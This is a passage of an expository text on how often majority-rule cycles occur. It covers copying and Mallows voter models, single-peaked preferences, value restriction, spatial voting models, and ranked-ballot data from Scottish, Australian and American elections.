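The law of large numbers is no use for a committee of three, so we have to calculate the probability of a cycle directly from the culture, meaning the assumed probability distribution over rankings. A convenient way to model agreement is the Pólya urn model, which Berg (1985) proposed in *Paradox of voting under an urn model* to study how similarity among voters affects cycles.

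Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, describe the standard procedure. The urn starts with one copy of every possible ranking, which for three options means six. The first voter draws a ranking at random and puts it back together with 6a extra copies of it, where a is a number that controls how strong the effect is. The second voter draws from the enlarged urn and does the same, and so on. With a = 0 this is impartial culture. As a increases, later voters become more likely to repeat an earlier voter's ranking. (Some writers use a for the number of added copies instead, as *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) does, so their a is six times as large for three options.)

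With three voters, the second voter draws from an urn holding 6 original rankings and 6a copies, and so gets a copy with probability a/(1 + a) and an original with probability 1/(1 + a). When the third voter draws, the urn holds 12a copies, so the probability of an original is 1/(1 + 2a).

If anybody draws a copy, two of the three voters have identical rankings. They form a majority on every pair, the group's ranking is the same as theirs, and a cycle is impossible. If nobody draws a copy, the three rankings are independent and equally likely, and the probability of a cycle is the familiar 1/18. The overall probability is therefore

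1 / [18(1 + a)(1 + 2a)].

The expected Kendall's tau between two voters is a/(1 + a), because a copied ranking gives a tau of 1 and an original one gives 0 on average.

| a | Expected tau | Chance that nobody copies | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 5.6% |
| 1/6 | 0.14 | 64% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 17% | 0.9% |

The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) found urn-model experiments in 20 of the papers it surveyed. A few of them drew the parameter *a* at random from a distribution with an average of 0.8. When *a* is 0.8, three voters produce a majority cycle among any given three options about 1.2% of the time.

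The middle row of the table is *impartial anonymous culture*, under which every possible count of voters per ranking is equally likely. When a = 1/6, each voter returns the ranking with one extra copy, and the two models are identical for three options. A direct count gives the same answer. Three voters can be distributed over six rankings in 56 ways if we ignore who holds which. Two of these are cycles, one for each direction of the circle, and 2/56 is 3.6%.

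With five voters there are 252 possible counts, of which 12 are cyclic, or 4.8%. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches 1/16, or 6.25%, a result Tsetlin and colleagues attribute to Gehrlein and Fishburn's *Condorcet's paradox and anonymous preference profiles* (1976). This is consistent with the theorem that cycles vanish in large electorates unless the culture is tied or cyclic, because the theorem is about independent voters, and in the urn model the early draws influence all the later ones. Each run of the model settles to its own set of proportions, which acts like a culture for the remaining voters. Under impartial anonymous culture, every set of proportions is equally likely, and 1/16 of them are cyclic.

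The probability of a cycle in a model of this kind can even exceed the impartial figure. Tsetlin and colleagues mention the *maximal culture*, which draws the number of voters for each ranking independently, so the total number of voters is not fixed. In that model the probability of a cycle is at least 11/120, or 9.2%.

### Three voters with a ranking in common

People may also agree because they respond to the same facts. If one holiday rental is cleaner and closer to the sea, several visitors will rank it highly without copying one another. The Mallows model represents this with a central ranking, and each voter's ranking varies randomly around it.

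A ranking's distance d from the central ranking, say ABC, is the number of pairs that the two order oppositely. Its probability is proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1. When φ = 0 everybody holds the central ranking, and when φ = 1 the model becomes impartial culture.

| Ranking | Distance from ABC | Weight | Probability when φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 1 | 8/21 |
| ACB and BAC | 1 | φ each | 4/21 each |
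| BCA and CAB | 2 | φ² each | 2/21 each |
| CBA | 3 | φ³ | 1/21 |

The weights add up to (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²). To form one of the cycles, the three voters must hold ABC, BCA and CAB between them. The product of these weights is φ⁴, and the voters can take the three rankings in six different orders. The opposite cycle needs ACB, BAC and CBA, whose weights multiply to φ⁵. Adding the two cycles, and dividing by the cube of the total weight because there are three voters, gives

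6(φ⁴ + φ⁵) / [(1 + φ)³(1 + φ + φ²)³] = 6φ⁴ / [(1 + φ)²(1 + φ + φ²)³].

The probability of a majority cycle is 288/9,261, or 3.1%, when φ = 0.5. It falls to 1.1% when φ = 0.3 and returns to 5.6% when φ = 1.

The expected tau between two voters is the probability that they agree on a pair of options minus the probability that they disagree, averaged over all pairs. If each voter orders a pair as in the central ranking with probability q, they agree on it with probability q² + (1 - q)² and disagree with probability 2q(1 - q), a difference of (2q - 1)². When φ = 0.5, q is 2/3 for A and B, 2/3 for B and C, and 16/21 for A and C. The differences are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.27, which average to an expected tau of 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.39 when φ = 0.3.

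Cycles quickly become rare in this model as the number of voters increases. Because A is first in the central ranking, its probability of being the Condorcet winner tends to 1. Caizergues and colleagues suggest that this is why the subject has received little attention, and they calculate the speed of convergence. For three options and φ = 0.5, their approximation gives A about a 0.03% chance of not being the Condorcet winner among 101 voters. The chance of a cycle is even smaller, because A is most likely to fail by losing narrowly to B, and B is then usually the Condorcet winner.

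### The same agreement in a different pattern

Two voters' rankings have almost exactly the same expected tau in the Mallows model at φ = 0.5 as in the culture where ABC has probability 1/2 and CAB and BCA each have 1/4. This culture is the limit of the near-cyclic example that Tsetlin and colleagues gave. Two voters drawn from it hold the same ranking with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16, or 3/8. Otherwise they hold different rankings from the same cycle, which have a tau of -1/3. The expected tau is therefore 3/8 - 5/24 = 1/6, or 0.17.

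But three voters drawn from it form a cycle with probability 6 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4, which is 18.75%. This is six times the Mallows figure, and more than three times the figure for impartial culture, where voters have no tendency to agree at all. Other cultures with the same expected tau also have very different results:

| Culture | Expected tau | Three-voter cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps: ABC 70.4%, CBA 29.6% | 0.17 | 0% |
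| Mallows model, φ = 0.5 | 0.17 | 3.1% |
| Copying model, a = 0.2 | 0.17 | 3.3% |
| ABC 1/2, CAB 1/4, BCA 1/4 | 0.17 | 18.75% |

ABC is the most common ranking in each culture, but the other voters' rankings differ between cultures. In the Mallows model, most of these voters hold ACB or BAC, which each differ from ABC on one pair. In the near-cyclic culture, they all hold CAB or BCA, the two rankings that can form a majority cycle with ABC. With two opposed camps, they all hold the reverse ranking, CBA, so at least two of any three voters hold the same ranking.

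The amount of agreement still sets an upper limit on how often cycles occur. Three voters in a cycle have an average tau of -1/3, and no group can have an average above 1. If a proportion c of groups have cycles, the overall average is therefore at most -c/3 + (1 - c). So when the expected tau is t, the probability of a cycle is at most 3(1 - t)/4. This limit applies to any three voters, however their rankings depend on one another. It is too loose to be of much use at moderate levels of agreement, since at a tau of 0.17 it is 62%. But at a tau of 0.9 it is 7.5%, so when agreement is very high, cycles must be fairly uncommon whatever the pattern of agreement.

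In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) treated the answers to national election surveys as cultures and drew 10,000 random samples of each size from them. With the rankings of the three main parties in West Germany in 1976, about 2% of three-person samples had a cycle. Respondents to this survey disagreed a lot, and only 8% held the ranking that the majority votes produced. Among French Communists ranking three presidential candidates in 1988, 53% held the same ranking, and none of the 10,000 three-person samples had a cycle. Five-person samples from an American survey of 1996 had intransitive majorities about 3% of the time.

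All these figures are below those for impartial culture. They are closer to the figures from the copying and Mallows models with moderate agreement than to those for the near-cyclic culture. But three surveys about well-known parties and candidates can't show that near-cyclic patterns are rare everywhere.

### Small risks in a long list

The calculations so far for committees of three all involve three options. A longer list contains many sets of three, so a cycle that is rare in any particular set has many chances to occur. If there are no ties, every cycle includes three options that form a cycle among themselves, so counting these cyclic *triples* is enough to detect whether a cycle exists.

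Ten options contain 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples. In the copying model with a = 1, the expected tau between voters is 0.5, and each triple is cyclic with probability 1/(18 × 2 × 3) = 1/108, or just under 1%. Even with this correlation, the expected number of cyclic triples is 120/108, or about 1.1.

At least five groups in six have no cycle anywhere in the list, even though the average is 1.1 cyclic triples per group. If any voter copies another, none of the 120 triples is cyclic. Nobody copies in only 1/(2 × 3), or one sixth, of groups. All the cycles occur in these groups, which often have several cyclic triples and average 120/18, or 6.7.

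Many of the cycles also involve only options that lose to a Condorcet winner. With seven options, three independent voters have no Condorcet winner 23.9% of the time. In the copying model with a = 1, this can happen only in the one sixth of groups where nobody copies, so the rate falls to 4.0%.

Cycles are distributed differently in the Mallows model, because voters rarely reverse options that are far apart in the central ranking. With φ = 0.5 and ten options, a voter reverses two neighbouring options a third of the time, but puts the last option above the first less than 1% of the time. Each of the eight triples of consecutive options has the same 3.1% chance of a cycle as before, so the expected number of cyclic triples among them is 0.25. Triples that span most of the list hardly ever form cycles.

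The same φ implies more overall agreement in a longer list. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments* describes a rescaled version of the parameter that corrects for this by using the ratio of the expected distance from the central ranking to the distance expected under impartial culture. With φ = 0.5, this ratio is 0.60 for three options and 0.32 for ten. A comparison that adds options while keeping φ fixed therefore also increases the voters' agreement.

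## Preferences ordered along one dimension or several

In the copying and Mallows models, cycles become rarer because voters tend to hold similar rankings. Voters who disagree sharply about which option is best can also avoid cycles if they agree on where the options lie along a single dimension. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) illustrate the idea with energy policy in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. Coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind power is cleaner and more expensive still. People who see the choice as one between cost and the environment will arrange the options in the order coal, gas, wind, whichever they favour. A ranking is *single-peaked* on this order if the person likes the options less and less as they get further from the favourite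 in either direction. With three options, a ranking is single-peaked exactly when it doesn't put the middle option last, so four of the six possible rankings qualify here and the two that put gas last do not.

### Why the median voter's favourite wins

Take an odd number of voters whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same order, and line the voters up by their favourites from left to right. Let M be the favourite of the *median voter*, the one in the middle of the line.

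In a vote between M and any option X to its left, the median voter prefers M. Every voter to the right of the median voter has M or an option further right as their favourite. M comes before X on the way left from that favourite, so these voters also prefer M. With five voters, M gets at least three votes, from the median voter and the two on the right. In general, the median voter and everyone on one side form a majority, so M beats X. The same argument with left and right exchanged shows that M beats every option to its right, so M is the Condorcet winner.

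To rule out a cycle among the other options as well, we can delete M from the list. The remaining options keep their left-to-right order, and every voter's ranking of them is still single-peaked, so the median voter for the shorter list has a favourite that beats all the other options on it. Repeating this step produces a complete majority ranking with no cycles.

Suppose that 50 people rank three energy sources in the order coal, gas, wind, another 50 rank them wind, gas, coal, and one person ranks them gas, coal, wind. The two large groups disagree on every pair of options. Gas is only one person's favourite, yet it beats both coal and wind by 51 to 50. Coal beats wind by the same margin, so the majority ranking is gas, coal, wind.

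A committee with one voter of each kind gives the same result, even though its members agree as little on average as the three voters in Condorcet's cycle. They avoid a cycle because they all place the options in the same order along one dimension, even though they rank them differently. List observes that unanimity would remove the paradox, but a common structure in people's preferences is enough.

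Sharing an order is nevertheless a demanding condition. A voter's last choice has to be one of the two ends of the line, since any option between them is closer to the voter's favourite than one of the ends is. Once that option is removed, the next-to-last choice has to be one of the two new ends, and so on. With k options, the voter chooses between two ends k - 1 times, so only 2^(k-1) of the k! possible rankings fit a given order. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, calculate that this is 67% of the rankings for three options, 33% for four, 13% for five and about 1% for seven. They add that hardly any political question has everybody's preferences lined up this way.

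### Value restriction

The economist Amartya Sen found a more general condition in 1966. His *value restriction* requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks best, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks worst.

To see why this prevents cycles, suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A majority of voters supports each result, and any two majorities share at least one voter. So at least one voter prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore holds the ranking ABC. By the same reasoning, at least one voter holds BCA and at least one holds CAB. This cycle therefore requires all three rankings, and a cycle in the opposite direction requires CBA, BAC and ACB.

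Condorcet's three voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Voter 1 ranks A best, voter 2 ranks it worst and voter 3 ranks it in the middle. B and C also appear once in every position, so the example breaks all three versions of Sen's value restriction. If value restriction holds, each circle is missing at least one ranking, and neither cycle can form.

The reverse is also true. If one ranking is missing from each circle, some option never appears in some position. Feld and Grofman go through the cases by supposing that ABC is missing from the first circle:

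| Also missing | What nobody does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| BAC | Rank C worst | Single-peaked, with C between the others |
| ACB | Rank A best | Single-troughed, with A between the others |
| CBA | Rank B in the middle | Polarised over B |

Single-troughed preferences arise when people want to be far from something. If a town must put a waste incinerator at the west end, the centre or the east end of its main road, and every resident wants it as far from home as possible, nobody will rank the centre best. Polarised preferences arise when everyone either loves or hates one option. A majority then ranks it first or a majority ranks it last, so it cannot be part of a cycle.

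Value restriction can take a different form in each set of three options, so rankings of more than three options can satisfy it without fitting any single left-to-right order. In one of Feld and Grofman's examples, three voters rank five options ABCED, ABDEC and ACDEB. No left-to-right order makes all three rankings single-peaked, because B, C and D each come last among those three for some voter. Value restriction still holds for B, C and D because nobody ranks D best among them. It also holds for every other set of three, and the majority ranking is ABCDE.

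Value restriction requires every voter to comply, and a single exception can create a cycle. Feld and Grofman show this with 50 voters who rank the options ABC, 50 who rank them BCA, and one who ranks them CAB. The first two rankings are both single-peaked on the order A, B, C. A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. The one exception could complete this cycle only because two of the three contests were so close, so we can't infer from the example how much harm a few exceptions usually do.

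### When only some voters share the order

In *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*, Niemi (1969) simulated groups of voters ranking three options, with all six rankings equally likely. He classified each group by the largest share of its members whose rankings were single-peaked on a common order. Groups with a larger share had a majority winner more often, and for a given share, larger groups had one more often than smaller groups.

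With three options, the middle option in the best-fitting order is the one that the fewest voters rank last. At most a third of voters rank it last, so if all rankings are strict, at least two thirds of voters have single-peaked preferences in that order.

In the smallest case, with three voters and three options, each voter puts a different option last with a probability of 2/9. Only two of the three voters then fit a common order. Each voter is equally likely to hold either of the two rankings that put that option last, and two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, one in each direction. A cycle therefore has a probability of 25% if two of the three voters fit, and 0% if all three do. Niemi notes that weighting these figures by how often each case occurs (0.250 × 0.222 + 0 × 0.778) gives the impartial-culture total of 5.6%.

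The same method gives exact figures for five and seven voters:

| Voters | Largest single-peaked share | How often this share occurs | Chance of a cycle when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 78% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 62% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 38% | 0% |
| 7 | 5 of 7 | 29% | 18.8% |
| 7 | 6 of 7 | 54% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 7 of 7 | 17% | 0% |

When the share of voters whose rankings fit a single order stays at 80%, increasing the group from five voters to fifteen lowers the chance of a cycle from 11.3% to 4.5%. At any fixed share above two thirds, the chance approaches zero as the group grows, because noticeably fewer than a third of voters rank the middle option of the best-fitting order last. Voters who rank another option last all prefer the middle option to it, and in a large enough group they give the middle option a majority over each rival.

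A share of exactly two thirds is an exception. The last places are then equally divided, all three contests become independent coin tosses, and the chance of a cycle stays at 25% however large the group is.

Under impartial culture, cycles become more common overall as the number of voters grows, even though they become rarer at any fixed share of voters with single-peaked preferences. This is because that share tends to fall towards two thirds in larger random electorates, and cycles are most common there.

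Feld and Grofman argued that the number of single-peaked voters did not really produce Niemi's results. They cancelled opposite rankings against each other, as in List's test for cycles, and pointed out that three options cannot form a cycle if the remaining rankings are single-peaked. With more than three options, every set of three must pass this test. Individual voters may hold any ranking, as long as enough opposing voters cancel the rankings that are not single-peaked, and different voters may cancel out in different sets of three.

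A small group with consistent views can therefore determine the majority ranking of a large electorate. Suppose that 950,000 voters choose rankings at random and another 50,000 have rankings that are single-peaked on the same order. The random voters largely cancel out, leaving margins of about a thousand votes. If the other 50,000 divide 60 to 40 on each pair of options, their margins are 10,000 votes, and their majority ranking becomes that of the whole electorate. Feld and Grofman suggest that newspapers and politicians who discuss every issue in left-right terms might create such a group, or give the whole electorate a slight tendency to rank options along that line.

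They also say that a minority of more than a few percent makes a consistent result very likely in small groups. This is true but doesn't show much, because with three options a random group already has a consistent result more than 90% of the time. In a group of 100, random margins are about ten votes, so a consistent minority of five would often make no difference.

The argument also depends on the rest of the electorate having random preferences. Feld and Grofman concede that several small groups, each with its own view of the relevant dimension, would not guarantee that cycles are avoided. A consistent minority also would not prevail if the other voters leaned more strongly towards the three rankings that together produce a cycle.

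### Whether discussion helps people share an order

If people need only agree on how the options are ordered along a dimension, discussion might prevent cycles even when it doesn't change anyone's mind about which option is best. List and colleagues call this kind of agreement *meta-agreement*. People first settle on a dimension, such as cost against the environment, then place the options along it in the same order, and then rank them by distance from their own favourite position.

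List and colleagues tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again. Across the polls, participants ranked the options on thirteen issues, most with three or four options and two with five. For each issue, the researchers found the ordering of the options that made the largest share of participants' rankings single-peaked, and measured that share.

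| Issues | Average share before | Average share after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with little public attention (Texas electricity policies, tax sharing near New Haven) | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 |
| Three with moderate attention (goals for Texas electricity) | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 |
| Three with a lot of attention (the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 75.1% | 74.5% | -0.6 |

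The starting shares in the three rows are not directly comparable, because shares tend to be higher when there are fewer options, and the three prominent issues had only three options each. Adjusting for the number of options leaves the pattern of changes the same. The largest single rise, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share their property-tax revenue. The options on that issue had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

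The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 4.6 percentage points on average, so people did not simply come round to the same opinion. Learning seems to have mattered more. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, the single-peaked share rose by an average of 14.7 points among participants who finished with high scores and by 5.2 points among the others. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax sharing. Most of the rise in the single-peaked share on tax sharing came while each half was discussing it, which makes the briefing papers and the passage of time less likely explanations.

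All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions, counting an option that at least ties with every rival, so the polls do not show that discussion reduced the number of cycles at the top. Even a list of five electricity goals had a winner, although only 23.7% of participants had rankings that were single-peaked on the best-fitting order, and the lowest possible share for strict rankings is 13.3%. List and colleagues also simulated a million groups choosing among three options and found, as Niemi had, that groups with a higher single-peaked share are more likely to have a winner. Their polls suggest that discussion raises this share, but also that real groups often have a winner even when the share is fairly low.

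### Two dimensions

Some choices can't be reduced to a single dimension. People choosing an energy source, for example, may care about cost, pollution, jobs and reliability of supply, and their views on one of these may be only weakly related to their views on another.

The *spatial model* of voting gives every voter and every option a position in space. Each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their own position, or *ideal point*. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) traces the model to work by the economist Harold Hotelling almost a century earlier. If the positions lie on a line, preferences are single-peaked and Black's theorem applies, but on a plane there may be no Condorcet winner.

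Suppose that three households must choose a site for a shared workshop. They live at the map positions (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6), and each wants it as close to home as possible. The table gives the distances to three possible sites:

| Household | A, at (1, 2) | B, at (4, 0) | C, at (4, 4) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at (0, 0) | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | ABC |
| 2, at (6, 0) | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 | BCA |
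| 3, at (3, 6) | 4.5 | 6.1 | 2.2 | CAB |

These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters. The households agree completely about the map and how to judge a site, but such agreement doesn't rule out a cycle on a plane, as it does on a line.

The economist Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when a plane has a point that no other point can beat. If the number of voters is odd and only one of them is at that point, the others must form pairs that lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Five voters at (0, 0), (-1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, -1) satisfy this condition. Any move away from (0, 0) makes things worse for the voter there and can please at most one member of each opposite pair, so at most two of the five will support it.

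The condition can fail if even one voter moves slightly. If the voter at (0, 3) moves to (0.1, 3), the point (0.01, -0.0001) beats (0, 0) by three votes to two. Real ideal points would almost never pair off exactly, and *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) describes the conditions for a Condorcet winner in two or more dimensions as very restrictive.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when the symmetry fails, majority cycles generally spread over virtually the whole space. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any point to almost any other, including points that every voter likes less than the starting point. The proof assumes only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Cycles can stop short of covering the whole space only if very restrictive conditions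 hold at their boundary.

The three households show how this works. If we reflect a site across the straight line through two of their homes, its distance from both homes stays the same. A new site slightly closer to the line than this mirror image will then be closer to both households, and beat the old site by two votes to one. Suppose that the workshop starts at (3, 2), near the middle of the triangle, and somebody proposes the following moves:

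| Proposed move | Households in favour |
|---|---|
| From (3, 2) to (3, -1.9) | 1 and 2 |
| From (3, -1.9) to (-3, 1) | 1 and 3 |
| From (-3, 1) to (10, 8) | 2 and 3 |
| From (10, 8) back to (3, 2) | All three |

After three majority votes, the workshop is well outside the triangle and more than seven units from the nearest home. Every household would now prefer the original site, and voting to return there completes a cycle of four sites. McKelvey pointed out that whoever controls the agenda could use such a sequence to reach almost any outcome, if voters consider only the two options in each vote.

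### A short list of options in the same space

McKelvey's theorem applies when every point in the space is available as an option. It shows that some set of options forms a cycle, and that somebody free to invent proposals can find one. It doesn't give the probability of a cycle among three or four fixed options. The households have a cycle among A, B and C, but if the only sites available were (3, 2), (3, -1.9) and (10, 8), the first two would both beat the third, so there would be no cycle.

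In a large electorate, a cycle among a few fixed options can be very unlikely even though the theorem applies. If voters are spread symmetrically around a central point, so that each group is matched by an equally large group in the opposite position, any straight line through the centre divides the electorate in half.

When two options compete, the line halfway between them separates their supporters. Unless this line passes through the centre, the side that contains the centre has more than half the voters. The option closer to the centre is on that side, so it wins. Majority voting therefore ranks options by their distance from the centre, which rules out cycles. The same argument works in three or more dimensions, with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line.

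A real sample of voters is never perfectly symmetrical, so McKelvey's theorem usually applies and cycles exist somewhere in the space. But in a large sample the asymmetry is small, and a majority can prefer the more distant of two options only if they are almost equally far from the centre, or so close together that the line between them still passes near it. In the five-voter example, the point that beat the centre was only a hundredth of a unit away. For three options scattered at random, a cycle usually requires all three to be at nearly the same distance from the centre, which takes two coincidences. With n voters, each coincidence has a probability roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the probability of a cycle is roughly proportional to 1/n.

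Merrill (1985), in *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, simulated elections with voters and candidates drawn from normal distributions. He varied the number of candidates, the number of dimensions, the correlation between dimensions, and how widely the candidates were spread compared with the voters. The study measured how well six voting systems pick the Condorcet winner, not how often there is none, but the same settings affect both. For instance, candidates who crowd near the centre will have closer contests and more chances of a cycle than candidates who are spread widely.

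Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, reports that when Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared models with hundreds of real elections in 2012, spatial models fitted far better than models in which candidates differ only in general excellence. Plassmann and Tideman later used a two-dimensional spatial model to estimate how often paradoxes occur under various voting rules with three candidates.

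A Condorcet winner existed in more than 99% of the three-candidate elections that McCune and Wilson (2026) simulated in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, so majority cycles occurred in less than 1%. They used a range of one- and two-dimensional models and simulated 100,000 elections for each, with 4,001 voters per election. In some models, voters formed a single bell curve on each dimension. In others, voters formed two clusters of varying tightness, either equal in size or divided 60 to 40.

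Under impartial culture, the corresponding figure for a large electorate is 91.2%. The comparison somewhat understates how often two-dimensional elections lack a winner, because McCune and Wilson give one figure for all their simulations together, and the one-dimensional elections must have a winner, apart from rare ties in distance or votes. If one-dimensional elections made up half of the total, an overall rate of just under 1% without a winner would mean just under 2% in the two-dimensional elections, still far below the 8.8% under impartial culture.

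Many of these simulated electorates were also symmetrical or nearly so. A large electorate can still produce a cycle if its voters are distributed asymmetrically in certain ways. Suppose a city of 300,000 people has a third of its population clustered closely around each of the three households' positions. Sites A, B and C then produce the same two-to-one cycle as before, however large the city grows in the same proportions.

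Small groups are rarely symmetrical. On a plane, three voters with different ideal points satisfy Plott's condition only if one ideal point is on the line between the other two. Any other arrangement makes a cycle possible for some set of options. Whether three particular options form a cycle depends on their positions, and figures from electorates of 4,001 voters are little help in estimating how often that happens in a committee of three.

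## What ballots from real votes show

When voters rank the candidates, we can count cycles directly instead of deriving their probability from a model. Most ranked elections in the United States use instant-runoff voting, which removes the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers each of their ballots to its next choice, and repeats until someone has a majority. The official count doesn't compare every pair of candidates, but many election offices publish the anonymous rankings, so researchers can compute every pairwise result and look for cycles.

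### Nearly two thousand elections

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, a paper that proposes a new way to count ranked ballots, looked for a Condorcet winner in three collections of elections:

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
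| Australia | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |

The American collection consists of 510 public elections from 2004 to 2024 and 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Across all three collections, only 16 of 1,936 elections (0.8%) had no Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture, a large electorate would lack a Condorcet winner 25% of the time with five candidates and 37% of the time with seven. These figures don't include cycles among candidates ranked below a Condorcet winner.

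Some of these elections could not have had a top cycle, because a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first beats every other candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) left such elections out of *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*. Only one of the 182 American elections they studied had no Condorcet winner, so first-choice majorities do not explain the low rate.

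Fourteen of the 16 exceptions were in Scotland, where most wards elect several councillors and parties often run more than one candidate. In the West Garioch ward of Aberdeenshire in 2022, for example, three of the eight candidates each beat the other five but formed a cycle among themselves. Two of the fourteen were probably ties. In these two wards, Todd and Volić found no single candidate whose worst defeat was smallest, as happens when two candidates draw with each other and beat everybody else.

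### The two American exceptions

In November 2021, five candidates ran for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. Yusra Arab, Cam Gordon and Robin Worlobah each beat both of the remaining candidates head to head by about two thousand votes or more. These three beat one another in a cycle: Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The instant runoff eliminated Gordon, so Worlobah faced Arab in the final round and won the seat.

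A year later, three candidates stood for the District 4 seat on Oakland's school board. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Officials first declared Resnick the winner because of a wrong software setting, but Hutchinson replaced him after they found the mistake.

Either cycle would have disappeared if a few voters had changed their preferences. If eight of those who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In Oakland, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner if 24 of those who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had preferred Hutchinson.

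The margins also depend on who counts the ballots. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) gives the Minneapolis margins as 226, 73 and 19. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) gives the Oakland margins as 256, 599 and 48. Both cycles appear in every count, and irregular ballots could easily account for differences of this size. In Oakland, 225 ballots gave two candidates the same rank, and 304 skipped a rank but named a candidate at a lower one. Election offices have different rules for such ballots. When a voter gives two candidates the same rank, for example, Oakland's office ignores the rest of the ballot, while Minneapolis's moves on to the next rank.

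### Incomplete ballots

Many voters rank only some of the candidates. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) found that 41.8% of voters in 430 sets of ballots ranked just one candidate, while 26.4% filled in the whole ballot. In 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, voters could not give a complete ranking because the ballot had too few places.

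Researchers usually treat the candidates a voter leaves unranked as tied for last place, which can hide a cycle. If every voter ranked only one candidate, each pairwise contest would compare the two candidates' first-choice totals, and such totals cannot form a cycle. The more such ballots there are, the more the majority results will tend to follow the order of first-choice totals, whatever the voters think of the other candidates.

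Incomplete ballots can also produce a cycle that full rankings would remove. In Oakland, 3,740 voters ranked only Resnick, so their ballots didn't count in the contest between Manigo and Hutchinson, which Manigo won by 46 or 48 votes. If 1,895 of these voters preferred Hutchinson and the other 1,845 preferred Manigo, Hutchinson was the true Condorcet winner. McCune considers the Oakland cycle "cleaner" than the Minneapolis one because Oakland voters could rank all three candidates, while Minneapolis voters could rank only three of five.

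We can fill the gaps by assuming that voters who ranked only one of the three leading candidates would have divided between the other two in the same proportions as that candidate's other supporters. McCune and Wilson use a proportional method to complete ballots in their own study. Applied to the ballot counts from McCune and from McCune and McCune, this assumption gives the following margins:

| Contest | Margin on the ballots as cast | Margin after filling the gaps |
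|---|---|---|
| Arab over Gordon | 225 | 182 |
| Gordon over Worlobah | 73 | 217 |
| Worlobah over Arab | 15 | 175 |
| Hutchinson over Resnick | 299 | 851 |
| Resnick over Manigo | 557 | 115 |
| Manigo over Hutchinson | 46 | 99 |

Both cycles remain, and the narrowest margin in each widens. The cycles are therefore not just a result of treating missing candidates as tied, though voters who rank only one candidate may differ from those who rank more.

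### Strategic ballots

Voters may also misstate their preferences on the ballot. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, two rank them BAC and two rank them CBA. B beats A four to three and C five to two, so B is the Condorcet winner. If A's three supporters *bury* B by ranking the options ACB instead, C beats B five to two. A still beats C and B still beats A, so the ballots now contain a cycle that isn't in the voters' real preferences.

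Strategic voting can also hide a cycle. If the first voter in Condorcet's example ranks the options BAC instead of ABC to keep C from winning, B beats both A and C.

There is little evidence that strategic voting often affects the public elections. In an instant runoff, a voter gains nothing by burying a rival, because lower choices count only after higher ones are eliminated. Graham-Squire and McCune also describe an unusually good opportunity for another kind of strategy. In Alaska's August 2022 special election for Congress, Sarah Palin's supporters could have stopped the Democrat, Mary Peltola, by ranking the other Republican, Nick Begich, first. The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a minor fourth, and few voters seem to have changed tactics.

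Tactical voting might matter more in small groups. Thirty baseball writers voted on the American League's 2016 award for the best pitcher. Justin Verlander had the most first choices, but Rick Porcello beat him head to head by 16 votes to 14, and two writers left Verlander off their five-place ballots. Calia and colleagues speculate that some writers ranked him lower to help Porcello, but they found no evidence for this in the literature.

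### Why small polls often lack a winner

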